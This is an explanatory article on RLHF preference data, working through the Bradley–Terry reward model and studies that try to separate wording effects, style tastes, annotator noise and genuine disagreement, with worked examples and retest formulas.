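# Separating paraphrase variation from genuine preference disagreement in human feedback

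## Preference data and the two kinds of variation in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers call the record of those choices preference data.

People often prefer different answers, and the same person does not always choose the same way twice. Some of this variation comes from wording. Two answers may say the same thing in different words, or someone may like a piece of advice in one phrasing and dislike it in another. Some of it arises because people want different things from an answer. The usual training method combines both kinds of variation into a single score, and researchers are increasingly trying to separate them.

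### From comparisons to a trained model

The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip they preferred. OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that work in three steps.

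1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On comparisons from about 33,000 prompts the team fitted a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.
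3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model, which in this role goes by the name *policy*, so that it produced answers with high reward. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the model of step one.

People who judge answers in this way are *annotators*. The one number in step two has to represent everything they care about. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on RLHF, Lambert lists what affects that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen.

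### From votes to scores

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The probability of a vote for A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A large gap in A's favor makes a vote for A nearly certain, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding five to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

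Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)). If a fraction p of the annotators preferred A, the average loss on the pair is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss bottoms out where σ(d) = p, that is, at a gap of d = log(p / (1 − p)). (This holds for one pair taken alone. A network that scores thousands of answers at once has to compromise between them.)

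When p = 1/2, the best gap d is zero, so the two answers get the same score, whatever produced the split. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as equally good and stored that as half a vote for each. If two annotators both do this, their total loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d). The total is the same if one annotator firmly prefers A and the other firmly prefers B, so the loss does not distinguish indifference from disagreement. Christiano and colleagues also let annotators say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data.

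The formula makes sense if each answer has one correct score and annotators report it with some error. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) state the assumption that an underlying human reward function governs the feedback. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that when this assumption fails because the votes come from people with different views, fitting one score to all of them is already a way of adding up votes, but one that nobody chose or can easily inspect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model follows the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

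### One question, four answers

Take the question "Should I tell a friend I dislike their partner?" Answer A is "Yes. Tell them once, honestly, and then let it go." Answer B is "No. It's their relationship, and you could lose the friendship over it."

A and B each have a rewording. A′ is "I think you should. It's a hard thing to say to someone you care about, but be honest with them a single time, and after that leave it alone." B′ is "I'd keep it to yourself. Who they are with is up to them, and speaking up might cost you a friend."

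If 60 of 100 people choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. It may be that 60 of them believe in candor between friends, 40 believe in staying out of it, and all of them would vote the same way next week. It may also be that all 100 are unsure, and each would pick A six times in ten. The gap is the same in both cases, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced votes alone cannot distinguish them. Split votes are common. Ouyang and colleagues' trained contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate the team called quite high.

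### Where wording comes in

Wording can enter this data at three different places.

**The two candidates may be paraphrases of each other.** An annotator who has to choose between A and A′ is then choosing between two wordings of the same advice. If the tone makes no difference to anyone, the votes should split about evenly, and equal scores are the right result. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) studied a similar case in *Compare without Despair*. They had raters compare summaries by two language models, with five different pairs of summaries for each source text. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. Random forced choices would all agree about 6% of the time, so the raters were not just guessing. But where the two models' summaries were hardest to tell apart, most sets of ratings were inconsistent. Paraphrase does not explain all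 of this inconsistency, because the measure of how distinguishable two models are also falls when each model's own summaries vary a lot between samples.

One person may judge the same content differently when it is reworded. For example, an annotator may prefer A to B but choose B′ over A′, where A′ and B′ are paraphrases of A and B. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. The pairs came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The same annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to another phrasing of it.

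Three pairs is little evidence, and the equivalence of the paired requests is debatable, since one reactor request is about ignoring alarms and the other is about suppressing the automatic shutdown. Also, no PluriHarms annotator rated the same request twice, so some of that 16.7% may be instability that would have appeared even with identical wording.

Annotators who explain their choices may give the same reason in different words. Among the 40 who prefer B, one writes "not your business", another "stay out of it", a third "that's for them to decide", and a fourth "you'll lose the friend". The first three give the same reason, so the four texts contain only two reasons.

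The evidence here comes from natural language inference, a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared annotators' labels with their written explanations and found that some annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations. In one case, both annotators pointed out that the first sentence never mentioned something, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

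Annotators also choose the same label for different reasons, which *LiTEx* (2025), a taxonomy of such explanations, calls within-label variation. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports it in about 13% of the items in its dataset. Even a single annotator's reasons can vary. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge the same statements against a text and against a picture, and in 157 of 850 paired explanations the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. The share elsewhere is probably lower, because the researchers picked those items for a shift in the pattern of disagreement between text and picture. Still, neither a vote nor the exact wording of an explanation is a reliable guide to what someone thinks.

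### Four terms

| Term | What it means | A case from the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase variation | Differences between texts, or between judgments of them, that come from wording while the meaning stays the same | An annotator picks A over B but B′ over A′, and shows no steady taste in phrasing that would account for it |
| Genuine disagreement | A stable difference between people about which answer is better, in content or in manner | One annotator picks "yes" in every phrasing because friends owe each other honesty; another picks "no" in every phrasing |
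| Style preference | A person's stable taste in length, format or tone; a form of genuine disagreement that wording alone can trigger | An annotator always takes the brisk A over the gentle A′, and takes brisk answers to other questions as well |
| Response noise | Variation in one person's judgments of the same item that reflects no stable preference | An annotator picks A over B on Monday and, tired, B over A on Thursday |

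Repeated judgments help separate these sources of variation. If the same person sees the identical pair again and chooses differently, the change is response noise. If the pair is reworded, a conviction about honesty between friends should still lead to the same choice, while paraphrase variation appears as a change of mind. Style preference is harder to identify because it also changes the choice when the wording changes. Unlike paraphrase variation, it is predictable, in that a person who chooses the brisk answer in one pair also chooses it in others. Seeing that pattern requires many judgments from the same person.

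### Why the line is not sharp

The definitions depend on the meaning staying the same, but people disagree about what belongs to the meaning. To someone who has just fallen out with a friend, the sympathetic clause in A′ may be the most useful part of the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example in which one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. *HumT DumT* reports that across several large preference datasets, the preferred answers have a tone about 4% less human-like than the rejected ones, while for greetings the preferred answers are 3% more human-like. These answers also differ in content, so the figures are only weak evidence that tone affects choice, but they do suggest that the tone people want depends on the occasion.

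A cleaner test holds the content roughly fixed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language-processing researchers to compare passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favor the polished text, the average for trustworthiness was −0.08, close to no preference. But some annotators clearly trusted the originals more, while others strongly preferred the polished versions, and these opposite preferences nearly cancelled out in the average. The study was a pilot with two raters per pair, and the polishing changed more than the wording. Miletić and Falk note that the model often removed references, which is a fair reason to trust a scientific passage less.

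Word choice causes the same problem. A machine may well classify "tell them you dislike their partner" and "tell them you have concerns" as equivalent, while a person could think the first is honest and the second evasive.

The line between response noise and genuine preference is also unclear. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several priorities at once. Someone may value both candor and a friendship, and a forced choice between A and B records only which mattered more to them that day. Their choice can change even though their priorities are stable, so treating the variation as noise discards information about those priorities. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who are told to pick the more "helpful" answer and may take the word to mean either informative or emotionally supportive. Each annotator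 is consistent, so repeating or rewording the answers would not reveal the difference in interpretation. The resulting disagreement looks like a clash of values, but some of it may come from a badly written instruction.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with A′, none of them prefers either one, and the votes split 55 to 45. A developer who treats every split as a division between people may start building a different model for each side. But if the same 100 people were asked again, about half would switch sides. Saravanan and colleagues list three responses to disagreement: averaging it away, personalizing, and asking further questions. Personalizing only helps if people have lasting preferences. Here the developer would use data and effort to fit each user to an accidental click, and the supposed groups could then appear in reports about what the public wants.

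The opposite mistake is to treat the votes of the 40 people who prefer B as noisy reports of a preference for A. A developer who does this may collect more votes to reduce the noise, but another thousand annotators will only make the estimate of the 60/40 split more precise, and the single score will still favor A.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what is lost when only a single winning answer is kept. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants and had three of them judge each of 107 prompts. Each prompt came with three answers, and participants could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least one answer besides the winner. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each judgment had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion. The result therefore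 shows that people will often accept more than one answer, but it can't show that those who accepted the discarded answers had a distinct outlook.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, and so is Chua and colleagues' opening example, the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. The two answers differ over what "Malaysia" refers to, so the dispute is easy to classify as a difference in wording. But a reward model that keeps only 1957 leaves out the date on which Sabah and Sarawak joined.

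## What annotators disagree about, and how often they contradict themselves

When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, developers usually keep the majority's choice and drop the individual votes. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of preferences about chatbot answers, initially included only these combined labels, and HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes to find out what annotators disagreed about.

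### How often annotators split

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the two answers in each pair separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other, and treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

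The researchers called a pair *diverging* if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that rule, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverge. The rule leaves out pairs where opposite preferences were all slight, so the share with any disagreement is higher. A stricter count, which includes only pairs with significant preferences on both sides, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, reversing the order of the two datasets. The measured rate of disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the rating scale and on which disagreements the researchers count.

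These rates don't reveal how many splits come from lasting differences between people. Suppose four annotators hold exactly the same view of every pair, and each of them accidentally votes against it 12% of the time. They will be unanimous on about 60% of pairs and split on the other 40%, which is close to the MultiPref figure. (This ignores ties and strength of preference, so it is only a rough comparison.)

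### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten causes, which they grouped into four classes.

| Class | Cause | What differs between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Underspecification | Each answer fits a different valid reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
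| Response style | Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Use of paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Literary quality, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether or how an answer declines on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
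| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether or how an answer pleads inability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | One answer does the task, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | Factual mistakes, invented content or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Style accounts for roughly half of the causes assigned in MultiPref and two thirds of those in HelpSteer2. The safety frequencies in HelpSteer2 are zero partly because its annotators saw fewer requests that a model might refuse, whereas MultiPref includes prompts from a collection built to test harmlessness. The frequencies therefore depend on a dataset's prompts as much as on its annotators.

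To check the categories, three of the authors coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the full set of causes for a pair, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's α, calculated to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, and the samples are small. Even if the frequencies drew on all 150 pairs the team read from each dataset, the 38% for verbosity could be off by eight points either way.

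### Content, style or only wording

None of the ten causes covers answers that say the same thing in different words. Underspecification clearly concerns content. When a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Errors also concern content, but annotators may split over an error only because some noticed it and others missed it or thought it minor. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group of integers, and an answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

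The style class is more mixed. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as verbosity, but the long answer contains advice that the short one lacks, so someone who prefers it may just want the advice. Complexity has the same problem. Format comes closest to pure presentation. In a comparison of two cities' hot pots, one answer went feature by feature and the other gave each city its own heading, and both arrangements could hold the same facts. With aesthetic taste, wording matters a great deal, but it is also part of what the user asked for. If the request is for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", a plain paraphrase would not fulfill it.

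Two refusals can differ in more than wording. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, one answer observes that every group can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologizes and rejects the premise of the question. An annotator could reasonably care about that difference.

Paraphrases may be missing because of how the team selected pairs. Annotators who see two wordings of the same advice will probably declare a tie or a slight preference, and the definition of a diverging pair excludes cases where nobody felt strongly. The ten causes therefore can't show how often annotators disagree over wording alone.

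Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that over 75% involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. If they are right, standard training has a serious problem, because the ordinary reward models they tested were about as decisive when annotators split as when they agreed. But the coders inferred the causes by looking at the answers. A visible difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split, and the team did not report how often answers differ in length when annotators agree. They also had no repeated judgments, so a split they attribute to verbosity could be between people who always want brevity and people who always want detail, or between four people with no settled preference about length.

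### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question to the same annotator is the obvious way to tell those cases apart, but researchers seldom do it. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

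Their own experiment used 50 items from each of four datasets, all items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart. On average, a worker repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's label 66.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement between workers must therefore be response noise, but subtracting one figure from the other does not give the amount.

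The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so the problem was not confined to a few careless workers. Choosing contested items probably lowered both averages. All of these tasks ask for a label, not a preference between answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to sort items. An item would count as subjective if annotators disagreed with each other but each answered consistently, and as ambiguous or difficult if they also contradicted themselves. By this scheme, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% ambiguous. To check the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and labeled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly (κ ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks), and their final labels had no significant relation to the annotators' actual consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues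 report this as a failure to validate the idea. It is also a reason for caution about the causes of disagreement given in *Diverging Preferences*, because it suggests that even trained readers struggle to tell from an item why people disagree about it. A reader can spot that one answer is longer much more easily than they can judge whether anyone has a stable view about length.

The retest closest to real preference data on pairs of chatbot answers is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called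 an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

Not all of the remaining 32% were reversals, since participants could also switch to "about the same". With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. The researchers deliberately picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers can't be the main reason participants changed their votes. Even among the "much better" votes, about a quarter had changed three days later. If MultiPref's annotators were similarly inconsistent, even the pairs with significant preferences on both sides would contain a fair amount of response noise.

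### Forty-four repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for self-contradiction in two datasets that other teams had collected, PRISM and PluriHarms. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries rated language models' answers, often on contested moral or political questions, without guidelines on what a good answer is. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests.

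To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. For PRISM, where some people happened to rate the same exchange more than once, they required a similarity of at least 0.9. PluriHarms contains no such repeats, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one annotator's scores for the two differed by 15 or more points on the 100-point scale. Fifteen points is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores.

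This gave 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Someone who scores two different answers to the same question 20 points apart has not contradicted themselves. In a robustness check with the same 0.9 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, with 54.9% of them inconsistent. That rate barely changes as the threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00, as one would expect if the check matched prompts and let the answers vary. The two rates, 20% and 55%, are too far apart for either to be a usable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

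In the 44 clearest cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, but the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types, mostly borrowed from research on surveys and decision-making.

They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers people give only because they were asked, without having an opinion. The idea goes back to Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, which found that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, looked almost random. One PRISM annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 one time and 15 another.

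Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. For example, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person might find that answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the user's prompt. The last was a real but unsettled view, from an annotator who gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

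Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to giving the same treatment to responses with no preference behind them and to variation that follows features a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation.

Scores alone can't separate the four types. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a swing from 10 to 100 looks the same whether the annotator has no opinion or a very unstable one. They classified cases mainly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and they decided that no one could for greetings. This helps explain why they labeled all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They also did not require the earlier conversation to match, so a score could change because the same reply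 was tactful in one conversation and evasive in another. In one of the 44 cases, a model agreed to change the subject after a discussion of slavery, and the annotator scored this reply 90 and 59.

The 44 cases also can't tell us how often large reversals happen, because the team selected them for their widely differing scores and did not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases do show that such reversals happen, including on items where it is hard to imagine a reason.

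### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 16.7% for PluriHarms requests that they judged equivalent is an average over three pairs with quite different results.

| Pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average harm rating of each version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
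| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so their ratings had little room to differ. With the app, individual ratings moved a lot but the averages stayed almost equal, which fits response noise, since random changes in both directions cancel out. With the reactor pair, the average dropped by about 15 points, so people tended to shift in the same direction. Something about the second version made many of them see less harm in it.

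That difference could be in wording or meaning, and the pairs are not close enough paraphrases to show which. A single researcher decided which ones were equivalent. One of the Goldman Sachs questions is about the most common degrees among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. They are equally harmless, but they are different questions. In the app pair, one version specifies that the researcher will look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere in the same analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues classify two requests about self-injury as *not* equivalent because explicit safety framing should lower a harm rating. By that rule, the app pair could also be classified as not equivalent.

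The doubt is greater because two very similar PluriHarms requests may be versions of the same original, written so that people would rate them differently. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, graded from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two versions of any one request in the final set.

For four further pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate one version as worse. In 7.9% of 392 cases, the annotator rated the other version as worse by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A subtle difference in meaning is a less likely explanation for these reversals, though someone who misread the scale would give the same ratings.

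The team also ran a small survey with 15 participants and two pairs of reworded requests. About 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. Yet the average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, which is hard to reconcile with only two people changing a rating that much. A careful experiment with strict paraphrases, and identical repeats as a control, would provide better evidence on rewording than all of these results, but neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to do this.

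### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, a developer's idea of what the public considers harmful would depend heavily on people who contradict themselves.

The claim depends on how the team measured inconsistency, and here they used neither repeated nor reworded items. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme they then calculated

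inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rating, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But a consistent annotator can also have a ratio near 1. Suppose one annotator rates every request involving children at 95, including a parent's question about online safety. Their variance within that theme is zero, and so is their ratio. A second annotator reads each request closely and rates the five in the theme at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous they are. If this person's ratings are just as spread out in every other theme, their ratio will be about 1, even if they would give the same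 ratings next week. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the harmfulness of their requests, so a careful annotator should rate requests on the same theme differently.

The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and the ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators are more permissive, but the same pattern could arise if some people react to an alarming topic and others to the specific request. Removing the half with higher ratios would also raise the overall average by only about half of the 13-point gap.

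The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. The detailed results come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per request and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the draws came only from annotators with low ratios, and for 11 when they came only from annotators with high ratios. The headline figure corresponds to 28 requests, the sum of 17 and 11, so it may combine the effects of two opposite filters. Removing half of the annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no such baseline. The simulation does support the more modest point that, with five votes per item, the choice of annotators can decide the label.

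### Inattention

Abercrombie and colleagues say that some of the inconsistency they found may simply come from annotators getting bored and no longer reading. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. The inconsistencies also vary with framing and type of content, which they say pure carelessness would not produce. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explain almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so developers could not easily use these traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

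The reply is only partly convincing. Someone can pass an attention check and still rate greetings without thinking. Carelessness would also vary with content if people paid less attention to dull items, and 18 of the 44 repeats in PRISM were greetings and other generic exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves suggest that the annotator who gave the echoed prompt's answer 47 and then 1 did not read it the first time. The reactor pair is better evidence against inattention, because carelessness alone does not lower the average by 15 points from one version to the other.

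The distinction hardly matters when an annotator had no opinion about a greeting or did not read it, because the score is response noise either way and a developer would want to give it less weight. It matters more for constructed preferences, where clearer instructions or separate questions about accuracy and tone might produce a steadier answer.

Measuring annotators' consistency need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reasonable measure of consistency. For a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Testing for paraphrase variation as well takes more work, because someone has to write the rewordings and check that they keep the original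 meaning.

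## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about the source of a disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced votes can't show whether voters were convinced or undecided. They also work out exactly how much such votes leave open and which further questions would settle it. Their results don't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for scores.

### Three numbers behind a vote

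Code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1, and the lack of a strict preference as 0. The zero covers ties, indecision, refusals and the feeling that two answers can't be compared. For a given pair, each person z has a long-run average m(z). It is +1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and 0.2 for someone who picks A six times in ten. Three numbers then describe the population:

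- μ is the average of m(z) over people, or the overall direction.
- τ is the variance of m(z) over people, or the persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of responses with no strict preference.

Most interfaces force a choice, so people without a preference have to click on something. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they flip a fair coin. Their clicks then cancel out on average, and the probability of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2. A 60/40 vote therefore means μ = 0.2. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so anonymous votes reveal them only as far as μ limits them:

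α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With μ = 0.2, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. Saravanan and colleagues prove this by constructing a population for each combination of values. τ is 0 when everyone in the population is identical, and largest when each person always picks A, always picks B or never has a preference. Mixing these two populations gives the values in between.

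An even vote has three extreme explanations:

| Population | τ | α | Forced votes | Same person asked twice | With a "no preference" button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | Changes half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | Never changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50/50 | Changes half the time | Everybody uses it |

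More forced votes would not help, because they would look the same in all three cases. For any test that uses these votes to distinguish two of the populations, the two error probabilities add up to one. So if a reward model trained on anonymous votes predicts a spread of opinion, that spread must come from the model's assumptions or from patterns across many pairs.

Even the estimate of μ assumes that undecided people choose either response with equal probability. They may instead favor the longer answer, or the one on the left. The average vote is then μ + cα, where c measures their bias and runs from −1 to 1. If half the responses express no preference, the rest divide evenly, and c is 0.4, the vote is 60/40 for A even though actual preferences are evenly split. When c is unknown, forced votes don't determine μ either.

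### Asking the same person twice

Now let annotators judge the same pair twice, and assume that a person's first answer has no influence on the second. Call the answers Y₁ and Y₂. For person z, the expected product is m(z) times m(z), or m(z)². The average of a square is the squared average plus the variance, so across people the expected product is μ² + τ. Subtracting μ² leaves

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ.

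Random variation in a person's answers doesn't carry over from one answer to the next. If each person answers twice and the two answers agree more often than the overall preference alone would produce, the extra agreement must come from lasting differences between people.

The same result is easier to use as a difference between two rates. Two answers coded as ±1 differ with probability (1 − expected product)/2. For two different people this is (1 − μ²)/2, and for one person asked twice it is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Therefore

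disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

With a 60/40 vote, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time. If each of the 100 annotators picks the majority option with 60% probability every time they are asked, each will also contradict themselves 48% of the time on a repeat, and τ is 0. If each annotator always gives the same answer, τ is 0.96.

This rule requires several people to judge the same pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no rate of disagreement between people to compare with their 68% consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues measured both rates, and their workers matched themselves 7.5 points more often than they matched each other. If all their tasks had offered just two labels, this difference would imply an average τ of 0.15, less than a quarter of the total variation.

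In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result for people who each have their own scores. If the votes are anonymous, the usual kind of estimator, which minimizes an average loss over the data, can't recover how much score gaps vary between people. Knowing that two votes came from the same person is enough, even if the votes concern different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict how likely one person is to make two particular choices, then apply it as if both choices were about the same pair. Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice, but the network may have to extrapolate, because its training data may contain no exact repeats.

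Stable behavior isn't always a preference. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, model annotator u's choice between items i and j as

(θᵢ + δᵢᵘ) − (θⱼ + δⱼᵘ) + γᵘ + noise,

where θ is a common score, δ is the annotator's personal deviation from it, and γ is a habit of clicking on one side of the screen. If the repeat has the same layout, someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly convinced. Placing the answers at random each time makes the habit cancel out.

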